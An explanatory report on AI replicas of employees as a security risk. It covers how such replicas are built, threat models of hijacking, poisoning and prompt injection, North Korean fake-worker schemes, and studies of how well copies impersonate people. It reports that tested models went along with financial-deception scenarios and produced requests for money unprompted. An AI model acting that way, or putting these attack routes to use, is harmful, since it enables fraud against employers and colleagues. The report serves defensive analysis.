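# AI replicas of employees as a security risk: impersonation, leaks and stolen access

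## What is a replica of an employee, and how is one built?

A replica of an employee is an AI agent built from one real person's work records, such as emails, chats and documents, to answer, write or act as that person would. Colleagues can ask it questions when the person is asleep, on leave or no longer with the company. Vendors mostly sell replicas as "digital twins", an engineering term for a computer model of one particular machine that is kept up to date with sensor readings. The term implies too close a likeness when applied to a person, because there are no equations for how an employee thinks and works, as there are for a turbine, whose model engineers can also check against the real machine.

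The modeled employee is the real person a replica imitates. An unauthorized replica is one that somebody makes or keeps without the consent of that person or of the employer. Replicas matter to security because each one brings together samples of the person's writing, confidential files and, in some designs, working access to the person's accounts, which an attacker would otherwise have to find separately. Colleagues may also believe a message from a replica because they trust the person whose name is on it.

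### Assistants, invented workers and deepfakes

Employers also use the phrase "digital twin" for AI assistants that save employees time but don't imitate them. Millennium Management, a $97 billion hedge fund, is offering a twin to each of its more than 7,000 employees, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium rolls out personal AI ‘twins’ to more than 7,000 employees*, a September 2026 article that relays Business Insider's reporting. Each twin has its own identity, email address, permissions and log of its actions. Employees email their twin and give it research, meeting preparation and inbox chores, but it cannot make decisions for them. Diana Meditz, who manages AI products at Millennium, has a twin that goes through AI news overnight and scans Meditz's inbox for internal updates before the working day.

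*Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes two separate AI projects for Meta's chief executive. One is a replica, an animated character that would talk to employees in his place. The other is a "CEO agent", an assistant rather than a replica, which is meant to fetch information for him.

Other AI workers have a job title or an invented human name but are not modeled on a real person. Millennium is also building one of these, a "digital risk analyst" that runs on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic describes the analyst's job as reasoning through risk positions and explaining how they change from day to day. An attacker who took it over might gain a lot of access but would not get any particular colleague's voice.

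A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that gives someone another person's face or voice. When a criminal uses one live, such as on a video call, a human still does the talking and has to know or guess what the victim's boss would say. A replica generates the words itself, with or without a face or voice. Corporate video avatars are closer to deepfakes. At Wasabi, a cloud storage company, a content manager made an avatar of the head of sales for an internal meeting, and the chief marketing officer later used an avatar to present to the board, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Those avatars copy how a person looks and sounds but not what the person knows.

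### The machinery underneath

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It adds one and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the calculation uses. The training program gives the model real text with the next word hidden, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and scores the prediction as −log *p*. The score is close to zero if *p* is close to 1 and large if *p* is close to 0. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After many rounds, the weights hold grammar, facts, habits of style and sometimes whole passages that the model can reproduce, an effect researchers call memorization.

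After training, the weights no longer change, and the model can draw only on them and on its context, the text it receives with a request. A chatbot can seem to remember last week's conversation because software around the model saved notes and pasted them back into the context. Engineers call these notes memory, which is easy to confuse with memorization, but the notes are stored in a database, outside the weights.

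Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on chosen data, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning on one person's emails makes the model more likely to use that person's phrasing. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the program adds to them. A company can then store one copy of the model and a separate adapter for each person.

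Retrieval gives a model access to a person's documents without changing the model's weights. Software splits the documents into passages, and a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into a list too, finds the passages with the closest lists, and adds their text to the context alongside the question so the model can use it to answer.

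An agent is a language model plus a program that lets it use tools, which are other software such as a mailbox, a calendar or a customer database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. To use protected systems such as a mailbox, the agent also needs a credential, which is anything that proves the right to enter a system. Often this is an access token, a string that the program presents instead of the person's password and that permits only certain actions.

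### Four ways to put a person into an agent

A builder can fine-tune a model on a person's records, which stores the person's manner and some of their knowledge in the weights. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Character-LLM, a research system of role-playing agents trained on profiles and experiences. A fine-tuned replica can answer without access to any documents, but its knowledge starts to go out of date when training ends, and nobody can read the weights to find out what they contain about the person.

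With retrieval, the builder keeps a general model and gives it a searchable store of the person's emails, chats and files. The store can take in new mail as it arrives, and the model can base an answer on an actual document. How well the model imitates the person's style then depends largely on which examples the search returns.

A skill file is a folder of written instructions that an agent can load. Anthropic introduced the format in late 2025, and Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs have since adopted it, according to the magazine The World of Chinese. Most skills describe a task, such as how to restructure an article and check its spelling. A replica in this form describes a person, such as what they look at first in a review and how they push back on a bad idea. A colleague can read it in one sitting and email it to anyone.

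Finally, the builder can write almost nothing about the person and instead connect a general model to the person's own mailbox, calendar and files. The agent uses the person's access tokens to look things up and act there. Millennium's twins are close to this design, although each has its own address and permissions. An agent built this way changes from an assistant to a replica once it starts answering other people in the person's place.

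Most real systems combine these designs, and press accounts rarely make clear which ones, because people say "trained" for all of them. The Straits Times wrote that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, "trained" an agent to think and write like him by feeding it podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. Allaire built it with Claude and named it the "Jeremy Allaire skill", which suggests that he used a skill file and probably didn't change any model weights.

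Viven is harder to place. It is a California-style startup pitch in its purest form, a twin for every employee, and

SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025) describes a customized language model for each employee, trained on emails, meeting notes and recordings, chat threads and internal documents. Read literally, that means fine-tuning, but Viven very likely relies on retrieval, whether or not it also fine-tunes a model. Josh Bersin, who heads a research and advisory firm that uses Viven, writes in *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) that the platform takes in "virtually all your activity" in the company's Microsoft systems and can report the latest conversation with a given client. Fine-tuning alone would struggle to do that, since the weights cannot contain a call that took place after training.

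### COLLEAGUE.SKILL, step by step

The system that Zhou and colleagues describe is open source, so anyone can follow the process from raw chats to finished replica. It began almost as a parody. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that its developer, Tianyi Zhou, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a whim that took under four hours to build. Zhou's description on GitHub, the code-hosting site, addressed people whose colleague had quit and left "a mountain of unmaintained docs". It offered to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills" and mentioned "cyber-immortality". Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that the project went up on March 30, 2026. Within five days it had more than 6,600 stars, GitHub's version of a like, and young office workers in China were sharing it as a meme about losing their jobs. By late May Zhou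 had co-written a technical paper on it.

In the paper's formal definition, a user supplies a short profile *p*, a source scope *c* and a set of materials *D*. The system returns a package *S* = (*A*, *M*, *L*), where *A* is a set of files, *M* is the metadata that other programs need to install them, and *L* is the package's history, including its version number and number of corrections.

The tool first collects material about the person being replicated, who need not be the one running it. It can import data from Slack, the Chinese workplace platforms Feishu and DingTalk, exported WeChat databases, email archives, PDFs, screenshots and pasted text. For a colleague, the useful material is design documents, code-review comments, decisions made in chat and notes on past incidents. The tool converts all this into a common form and saves it in a local folder.

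A language model then goes through the material twice, with different instructions. One pass, the capability track, collects how the person works: responsibilities, technical standards, review criteria, rules of thumb and lessons from past mistakes. The other, the behavior track, collects how the person deals with others, including preferred expressions and rules of interaction. Zhou and colleagues keep the two apart because they think many failures of imitation come from mixing up factual knowledge, judgment about procedure and surface tone. Their example of a capability is a reviewer who checks authentication, input validation, rate limiting, response format and exposure of sensitive data before anything minor. Building the replica does not change the model's weights.

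The tool writes the results into seven files:

- *work.md* and *persona.md* hold the two tracks as plain text that a user can edit.
- *SKILL.md* combines both tracks with operating rules, and is the file an agent loads to act as the full replica.
- *work_skill.md* and *persona_skill.md* let an agent load one track without the other.
- *manifest.json* and *meta.json* carry the installation details, the record of where the material came from and the version history.

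An agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex first sees only the skill's name and description, and loads the rest when someone invokes the skill. The agent then picks the behavior rules that fit the situation and applies the capability track to the task. Zhou and colleagues stress that this is not meant as open-ended impersonation, and the work-only file lets a team keep a colleague's review standards without the colleague's voice. But the persona-only file is a compact guide to how one real person talks, and its format doesn't limit it to benign uses.

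Zhou and colleagues expect mistakes, so a user can correct the replica in ordinary language. If the complaint concerns the work, the tool writes a patch to *work.md*, which replaces the section with the same heading or, if there is none, adds new text. A complaint like "he would not say that" becomes a record with fields for the scene, the wrong behavior and the correct one. The tool archives the current version before applying either kind of change, then raises the version number and regenerates the files that depend on the edited one. A user can list old versions, restore one or delete them. The archive keeps whatever a correction removed until someone deletes the old versions that contain it.

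Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the replica resembles the person, and they do not claim to have found that their skills "faithfully reproduce a person" or improve anyone's work. They report that the project had about 18,500 stars, and that its public gallery held 215 skills from 165 contributors on May 28, 2026, but they do not treat these figures as a sign of quality. They suggest building full, work-only and persona-only versions from the same evidence and comparing them on the same tasks. They also warn that corrections can write the editor's bias into the replica. That seems right, since an editor who says "he would not say that" may be objecting to something the person did say.

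### Who runs replicas in late 2026

The best-documented replicas are of senior leaders who chose to have them made. The clearest example is Circle's replica of Allaire, which is an AI skill. He first used it to draft his own writing, liked the results, and opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before bringing them to him. Its sources include internal communications, so it contains information that isn't in Allaire's public record.

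Meta's AI character of Mark Zuckerberg was still at an early stage in April 2026, according to unnamed people familiar with the project cited in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. They said Zuckerberg was personally helping to train and test it, using material that included his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy. Meta also planned to use his images and voice, which would give the character the look and sound of a deepfake as well as the knowledge of a replica. Mary Hamilton of Accenture has a similar digital twin. IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* describes a physical likeness, case studies for subject knowledge, and further work to capture how Hamilton answers questions.

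Replicas of ordinary staff are less well documented, and much of the evidence comes from people with a commercial interest in them. Viven announced $35 million in seed funding in October 2025 and named the consulting firm Genpact, the design firm RedCrackle and Eightfold AI as early customers. Genpact uses Viven's twins across its leadership teams. Eightfold is not a very independent customer, because Viven's co-founder, Ashutosh Garg, also founded it. Viven's permission system limits what each colleague can learn from a twin. The company also advertises twins that make decisions on the employee's behalf, which Millennium's cannot do.

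Josh Bersin describes daily use most concretely. All of the slightly more than 45 people at his firm have a Viven twin, and the firm had tried the product for six months. Staff can ask a co-founder's twin for tomorrow's action items or the finance chief's twin about accounts receivable. Bersin's own twin draws on 15 years of email, and he reports that many people on the customer success team ask it for advice. He also invites readers to contact his firm about the product, so his verdict that it is "groundbreaking" carries less weight. His list of what the twins can answer is more useful because it shows how much company information someone can get with one question.

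A gaming media company in Shandong province, China, has kept an AI copy of an employee who resigned, with that person's consent. The copy introduces itself as the former employee's digital avatar, answers routine questions, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations, so it combines a model of the person with work tools. An anonymous source at the company told Hou that the copy was not as smart as the real person.

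Workers have also begun to create replicas of themselves independently of any employer. In October 2026, *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) described TwinCafe, a platform Garg had recently launched. Job seekers upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to a twin that recruiters can question.

For an attacker, the designs differ most in what there is to steal and where it is kept. A vendor's product may combine several of the designs in this table, and any design can add memory.

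| Design | What it stores | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | The person's phrasing and some facts, spread across many numbers; sometimes whole memorized passages | A model or adapter file, on the servers of the employer, the vendor or the model's provider |
| Retrieval over a personal store | Copies of emails, chats and documents, cut into passages, with a list of numbers for each | A search database that the employer or vendor runs |
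| Skill file | A readable summary of how the person works and talks, with corrections | Text files on every machine where someone has installed the skill; in COLLEAGUE.SKILL, also a local folder of source material and an archive of old versions |
| General model with the person's accounts attached | Little about the person; access tokens and logs of actions | Tokens with the agent or in a separate store for secrets; the records stay in the mail, chat and file systems |
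| Memory, added to any of these | Notes from earlier conversations, which can include who asked what | A database beside the agent |

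## How could a replica be attacked, and has it happened?

As far as public reports show, nobody has yet broken into a company's working replica of an employee. Threat models describe what an attacker could gain, who would want it and what access they would need first, and some real crimes resemble part of such an attack. The most detailed threat model comes from a company that sells security software.

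### What a replica adds to a stolen mailbox

Someone who breaks into an employee's mailbox gets confidential knowledge, thousands of samples of the employee's writing style and a record of past decisions. The thief can use a language model to turn these into an unauthorized replica, since COLLEAGUE.SKILL accepts email archives as input. A replica run by the company is therefore worth attacking only if it offers something the mailbox doesn't.

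A replica may answer people who have no access to the employee's mailbox, and an attacker who doesn't know the company's jargon can question it in plain words. It may also hold access tokens for systems other than email. *From Role to Person* (2026), a paper on trust in such systems, uses the term *twin agent* for an agent that stands in for a particular person, and notes that such agents deal with "people who have real relationships with the person being represented". An attacker can't copy those relationships, but can exploit the trust in them by sending messages through a channel that colleagues already associate with the person.

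### Who would attack, and from where

In March 2026, TrendAI, a brand of the security company Trend Micro, published an analysis of "employee digital twins" by Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues. It lists four kinds of attacker: criminals after money, states, industrial spies and malicious insiders.

Criminals would want the replica of a finance chief or a purchasing manager because it would help them commit business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain payments or data. Prosecutors have already charged three people with using AI in this kind of fraud, impersonating executives and attorneys to steal about $129 million, often from accounting departments, according to the Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026).

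States look for secrets and often begin with phishing, sending messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy to get the reader to give up a password or open a harmful file. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that tried to steal AI policy experts' logins by posing as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House employee. A competitor would be more interested in the replicas of salespeople and research engineers, which hold information about clients, prices and designs. Insiders may not need to break in, and Gelfand and colleagues expect them to target executives' replicas, or their own when they leave the company.

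What an attacker can do depends on their access. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026), an academic study of skill files that imitate a person, describes two kinds of attacker. In its setup, a process distills a person's records into a skill file, which an agent then loads. The stronger attacker can read the file, while the weaker one can only send the agent inputs and see its outputs. Both want information tied to the person, which covers names and other identifiers as well as preferences, decision patterns and style. If the process wrote something private into the file, the stronger attacker can read it even if nobody ever runs the agent. The weaker attacker has to extract it by questioning the agent.

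Attackers can start from more places than these two. Some can only ask the replica questions, for example through the link that a TwinCafe user sends to recruiters. An attacker with a colleague's account, either stolen or their own, is better placed, because a replica with a permission system like Viven's may give a teammate answers that it would withhold from others. An attacker who gets the files (the weights, the search database or the skill file) can run the replica on their own computer and ask it anything, as often as they like, without leaving anything in the company's logs. An attacker who controls the platform, through an administrator's login or a break-in at the vendor, could expose every replica on it and would be able to change the replicas' answers.

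An outsider with none of this can still write to the modeled employee. If the replica reads incoming mail, the outsider can try prompt injection, which means planting text for an agent to read so that it follows the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Poisoning means altering the data a replica learns from or looks up so that its answers change. A poisoned document need not contain instructions, since a false note that a supplier has changed banks is enough if the replica later repeats it to someone in accounts.

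### TrendAI's four layers and three routes

Gelfand and colleagues divide a replica into four "layers of identity". The status column gives their own estimate from early 2026.

| Layer | What it holds | Status | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Expertise, code, processes, contacts | Deployed | Ask a senior engineer's replica about known weaknesses in the login system |
| Personality | Tone, phrasing, habits of conversation | Deployed | Write to colleagues in the person's manner |
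| Mindset | Decision patterns, priorities, tolerance for risk | Emerging | Ask a finance chief's replica how much the company could spend without board approval |
| Trust | Who defers to the person, and whose urgent requests get immediate action | Theoretical | Pick out the colleagues who will comply without checking |

Robert McArdle, a co-author of the analysis, gave more examples in IT Brew's *Employee digital twin attacks will be a bigger problem than credential theft* (2026). A replica of someone on the security team might reveal how often the team scans the network. An attacker who controlled the head of IT's replica could ask department heads to install a malicious software update, and McArdle thinks they probably would.

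The four layers are a useful checklist of information, but they aren't separate parts that a thief could take one at a time. In a retrieval system, the same folder of old emails supplies the facts, the tone, the past decisions and a good deal of evidence about who answers whom quickly. An attacker who copies that folder has the raw material for all four layers, even if the vendor never built a "trust layer". The theft of a simple replica is therefore worse than the status column suggests, but it is also less distinctive as a threat because the original mailbox holds the same emails.

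McArdle and his co-authors are also inconsistent about how much of this exists. They list mindset as "emerging" and say that most current implementations cover the first three layers, but their conclusion places mindset and trust among "design objectives" that nobody has deployed. They regard mindset as the most dangerous layer, so the uncertainty affects a central part of their argument.

An attacker can reach a replica by three routes, which the analysis calls hijacking, poisoning and shadow creation.

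Hijacking means taking control of a replica that a company already runs. The attacker might steal a login to the platform, steal an API key (a string that lets a program use the platform directly), take over an open session, or compromise the vendor. The replica keeps answering in the employee's name while the attacker controls what it does. Gelfand and colleagues think any replica design could be attacked this way.

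An attacker can poison a replica without controlling it, by changing the emails, documents, meeting transcripts or performance reviews that feed it. The replica then behaves normally except on the points the attacker cares about. In a fine-tuned replica the false material changes the weights, while in a retrieval system it stays in the document store until the system retrieves it to answer a question.

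Shadow creation produces an unauthorized replica. A rogue administrator can build one of an employee who has left, someone can restore a deleted replica from a backup, and an outsider can build one from what a person has published. Senior people with many interviews and talks online are the easiest to copy this way.

The analysis rates agents that mainly work through tools as less open to poisoning because their behavior comes from the tools rather than from anything learned. That seems too generous, since an agent connected to a live mailbox reads whatever strangers send it, which is how prompt injection usually starts. The analysis leaves prompt injection out of its three routes but mentions it later, as something that TrendAI's own software blocks.

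### Can a company reset a stolen replica?

The boldest claim in the analysis is that a stolen replica is a permanent loss, because a company can reset a password but cannot make an attacker forget an employee's identity. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker took.

If a criminal uses a stolen platform login to question a finance chief's replica, the company can lock the criminal out by ending the session and changing the password. If the replica held access tokens, the company can revoke them and issue new ones. Gelfand and colleagues accept this in practice, since their advice for suspicious after-hours activity ends with replacing the credentials. Poisoning is often reversible too. An administrator can delete a false document from a search database, and can restore a fine-tuned replica to an earlier version if someone works out when the bad data went in.

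An administrator cannot recall the weights, skill file or stored emails once an attacker has copied them. The person's style will stay useful to the attacker for years, because people rarely change how they write. Some of the stolen knowledge, such as a cash balance, will be out of date within weeks, but a flaw in a login system stays useful until someone fixes it.

So the claim holds for copied style and knowledge, but not for access. It is also less distinctive than it sounds, because nobody can reset a stolen email archive either, and that is a closer comparison than the stolen password the analysis uses. The claim holds only partly for trust, because a company can tell staff to ignore the replica and to confirm requests through a separate channel known in advance, such as a call to a listed number (an out-of-band check). Gelfand and colleagues name this kind of confirmation as the exception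 to their claim that checking who is really speaking becomes "virtually impossible".

Trend Micro's forecasts need similar care. *Employee Digital Twin Attack Surfaces* (2026), a one-page summary, counts from March 2026 and predicts complete replicas within six months, attackers beginning to target them within 12 to 18 months, and replica compromise surpassing credential theft "in severity" by the end of 2027. The full analysis omits "in severity", so a reader could take it to mean that such attacks will become more common than stolen passwords, a much stronger prediction. The first deadline passed in September 2026. Press accounts of the replicas now in use describe nothing like a trust layer, but in the same list, Trend Micro also predicted that the four layers would stay partly theoretical, so it is hard to say what would count as a failed forecast.

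The second forecast extends a perceived pattern in earlier fraud, from phishing to compromised accounts to deepfakes, and puts stolen replicas next. The weakness in this forecast is that criminals kept using the older methods when new ones arrived. Phishing is cheap and still works. An attacker who can get a payment with a plain email has little reason to steal a replica first, at least until replicas are common and poorly guarded.

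Trend Micro (2024) warned of a similar threat in its December 2024 predictions for 2025, which included malicious "digital twins", language models trained on leaked personal information to mimic an employee's knowledge, personality and writing style. When the company's researchers returned to the subject in 2026, they still had no case of a compromised replica to report. That doesn't refute the earlier warning, which described only a possibility. The researchers called their method "predictive threat modeling", and their article ends by presenting the TrendAI products that would help. Their account of what could go wrong is sensible, but their dates are guesses, and they gain if customers believe them.

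### The incident record

Gelfand and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly documented compromise of a replica, and none seems to have become public as of early December 2026. They also proposed six additions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks, because it has no entries for replicas.

The lack of reported attacks on replicas is weak evidence that they are safe. Few companies run replicas, and fewer would disclose that someone had questioned one improperly. A company might not notice, since an attacker using a colleague's stolen account to ask a replica about accounts receivable looks much like the colleague asking. If an attacker stole a replica along with the mailbox behind it, the public would probably hear only about the mailbox.

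Two cases come close to an attack involving a replica. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that malware had taken the files of someone's personal AI agent, including instructions and keys, though it seems to have picked them up by accident while looking for ordinary secrets. That agent was an assistant and did not imitate its owner. The second case involved a real employee's identity. *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Star Blizzard, a Russia-linked hacking group, used data and identities stolen from one US organization to phish and breach another. No replica was reported, but one would make that kind of attack easier to sustain over a long correspondence.

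### The fake employees of North Korea

TrendAI's analysis gives one example of attacks "in the wild", the North Korean operators who take remote jobs under false names. This is the nearest large-scale precedent for a replica attack, although TrendAI acknowledges that these workers used fabricated personas rather than replicas.

The scheme is older than the current AI tools. The United Nations estimates that it has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, and court records show that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies have unknowingly hired thousands of the workers (Fortune, 2025). The workers send their pay to the North Korean state, which uses it to fund weapons programs. Facilitators in countries such as the United States run "laptop farms", where they keep the computers employers send so that workers abroad can control them remotely and seem to be local.

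In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described how operators were using Claude at every stage of getting and doing a job. They used it to write career histories and portfolios for people who did not exist, tailor résumés to job advertisements, get help during coding tests and, once hired, do the work. About 80% of the use that Anthropic saw was consistent with active employment. By subject, 61% was work on the parts of websites and apps that users see, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers and databases. In one of the report's simulated examples of requests, the user asks what a message about having had the first picnic of the season means.

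Anthropic concluded that the operators could not write code or communicate professionally without help. That may be true of the people whose accounts it examined, who relied heavily on Claude. But the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States and ten other countries issued in July, describes workers who often have high-level technical skills. Probably both kinds of worker exist, and AI has let the scheme hire from a larger pool.

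Fake employees, unlike replicas, have identities that are invented or taken from strangers. According to the FBI alert, some impersonate real people, using identity documents that others supply. The new employer has never met the real person, so nobody there can notice that the worker doesn't sound like them. A replica has to convince people who know the modeled employee well, which is harder, but it starts with trust that a new hire has to earn over months. The fake worker is also a human, or a team taking turns, helped by AI, while an attacker who took over a replica could leave most of the talking to the software.

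TrendAI also says that fake employees get only technical jobs, while stolen replicas would let attackers target executives. The claim about technical jobs is already out of date. The security firm Huntress has found North Korean applicants moving into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. TrendAI calls a stolen replica "indistinguishable from the original", but its analysis includes no test of this.

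The fake workers may also matter to replicas for a more practical reason that TrendAI's comparison leaves out, which is that once hired, they have a colleague's account, one of the starting points an attacker needs. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Material Security found suspected operators getting as far as onboarding, in some cases at firms where any new account could open sensitive files. Such a company might well leave its replicas open too. If it had a replica like Circle's, which is open to all staff and draws on internal communications, a fake hire could question it in the first week without needing to steal anything.

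## How closely can a replica pass for the real person?

TrendAI claims that nobody could tell a stolen replica from the original. Academic researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly on friends, strangers and survey respondents instead of colleagues. Imitations of writing style and voice fool many people for a few minutes, and imitations of faces probably do too. Replicas reproduce personal knowledge less consistently, depending on what they can look up. They are much worse at copying a person's judgment than any of these.

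### Three minutes with a friend or a copy

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of text imitation on people who know the person being imitated. The researchers built copies of 12 people from their private message histories, some going back 11 years, and recruited 114 of their acquaintances, friends and relatives as judges. A judge chatted for three minutes through a plain web page with either the real person or a copy, then rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and gave a reason. After each chat, the researchers told the judge which it was.

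Every chat began with one of 120 topics. Some, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, required little more than imitating how the person talks, while others, such as a favorite vacation, required the person's memories. The researchers timed the copies' replies to match the real person's typing speed.

The researchers made the copies in two ways. For the prompted copies, they gave a large commercial model one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages and told it to write like that person. For the fine-tuned copies, they trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Each training example paired a conversation so far with the reply the person actually sent. All but one of the copies could also draw on a store of the person's memories.

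| Partner | Chats | Judged human | Rating on style topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.5% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, 500 training examples | 94 | 25.4% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples | 111 | 35.1% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, full history, no memory store | 93 | 42.1% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
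| Llama, full history, simple search | 48 | 40.8% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama, full history, layered memory | 108 | 44.4% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Judges took the real person for a machine in almost three chats out of ten, so even a perfect copy would have passed as human in only about 71% of chats. The best copy got a good part of the way to that figure. It was a small model from 2024, and it beat much larger ones because fine-tuning taught it the person's tone. The prompted models wrote polished, over-enthusiastic messages that sounded like an assistant.

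The layered memory works like an index. A language model turns old conversations into notes on particular events. It then merges related notes into broader ones, and those into general statements about a period of someone's life, such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, a separate model reads only the general statements, picks the relevant ones and opens the notes beneath them. It gives the copy at most seven memories. Shi and colleagues designed this because ordinary retrieval kept returning disjointed or outdated fragments.

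Memory helped with personal topics, where the rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2. On style topics the rating fell slightly, partly because the small model inserted remembered details into chats where they didn't belong. The share of chats in which the copy passed rose by two percentage points, less than the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't establish that memory makes a copy more likely to pass.

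The result for 500 examples is more worrying for a company. With that little data, the small model did about as well as the best prompted one. Shi and colleagues write that it could exceed the prompted models, but the difference is under half a point on fewer than 100 chats each. Many office workers send 500 chat messages in a month. The computing needed to train a copy cost less than $5, so the messages are the harder part to get, and anyone who has stolen a mailbox already has them.

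### What gave the copies away

The fine-tuned copies jumped between topics or changed their opinion halfway through a chat, which the prompted ones mostly did not do. Shi and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since real friends often text about events outside the conversation that the model has no information about.

Judges who asked about the present did best. Questions about the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the other person was and what was going on there, consistently exposed the copies. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character. Tricks to make a model break its instructions also did poorly because most judges knew only old ones. Friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person, so being close to someone helped less than regularly reading their messages.

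The question about the present worked because these copies had no calendar, inbox or web search. A company's replica may have all of these, and could look up that its owner is on a train to Boston and has a board meeting at three. The best giveaway in the experiment would therefore be one of the first to disappear in a replica used at work. This gives an attacker who takes over a company's replica an advantage over one who trains a copy on a stolen archive.

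### From a parlor game to a fraud

The judges in *IMPersona* knew they might be talking to an AI and spent the three minutes looking for signs of it, which made them harder to deceive than a colleague who gets a message in the usual chat window. But nobody asked the judges to move money, and a request to change a supplier's bank details should make a careful accountant more suspicious. The topics were also social, such as hot dogs, so the results are weak evidence of whether a replica could discuss a late invoice with someone who has worked on the account for years. Most judges were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at spotting a chatbot.

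Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually went along with scenarios of financial deception, including made-up emergencies. Many refused when asked directly, but some produced requests for money without being told to once the researchers had supplied the name of a payment account.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is also from 2024, but its design is stricter. A judge chats with the real person (the "target") and an impersonator at the same time, in the same room, and has to say which is which. Each round lasts up to ten minutes and has a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules bar personal questions unrelated to the topic.

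Wellyanto and colleagues first ran 30 rounds with humans only, in groups of three who knew each other well. The judges picked the right person in 17 rounds, no better than guessing. Even between friends, text about elephants reveals very little about who wrote it. The judges who guessed wrong were still 72% sure on average.

The researchers then built a copy of the lead author from 434,085 messages over about ten years, a personality test, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. They did not fine-tune a model. For each reply, the software retrieved 50 old passages and added them to the prompt, for about four cents. The judges were 20 of the author's friends, who had known him for two to 13 years and did not know that an AI was involved.

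When a friend and the copy both posed as the author, the judge chose the copy in 7 of 10 rounds. When the author himself took part, the judge chose him in 13 of 20 rounds and the copy in 7. Neither result differs reliably from a coin flip, and the author was typing in two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. When asked directly afterwards, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that any player might be an AI, which is more relevant to fraud than how often the copy won.

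The copy's main fault was overdoing the imitation. One friend complained of too many emojis. Another noticed "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and a third thought the copy said "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation, when the author tends to save it for the end. The copy also ignored an insult that the real author would have answered. It rarely invented facts, but it seldom used real ones either. When the author mentioned New Orleans, a friend remembered the bachelor party there and knew it was really them, but the copy made no use of the same exchange.

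### Strangers are easier

Some colleagues have worked with the modeled employee for a decade, while others have only exchanged a couple of emails. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much familiarity helps people tell a person's own messages from a replica's. They took about ten years of one volunteer's private messages and built several replicas on a small model, using fine-tuning, retrieval, a memory system and combinations of these. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the volunteer's own reply and the replicas' replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

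The friends most often ranked the real reply first, but the strangers preferred one copy's replies to the real ones by a wide margin. Business email compromise often targets suppliers, new hires and people in other offices, who are more like the strangers than the friends.

Guo and colleagues also found that the methods for building a replica have different strengths. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter. Retrieval and memory were better at questions of opinion and preference, since the model could look up what the person had said. Combining methods worked best overall, and fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69% of paired comparisons. An attacker therefore gains most from a replica that uses both fine-tuning and retrieval, or from the files needed to add whichever is missing. These results come from only one volunteer, though.

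*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers far more people in much less depth. It tests how well models predict the replies of Chinese microbloggers, Telegram users and characters from old novels. In the multiple-choice version, the model reads some of a person's history and picks the real reply out of four. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 76% and GPT-5 71%, against 48% for the much older GPT-3.5.

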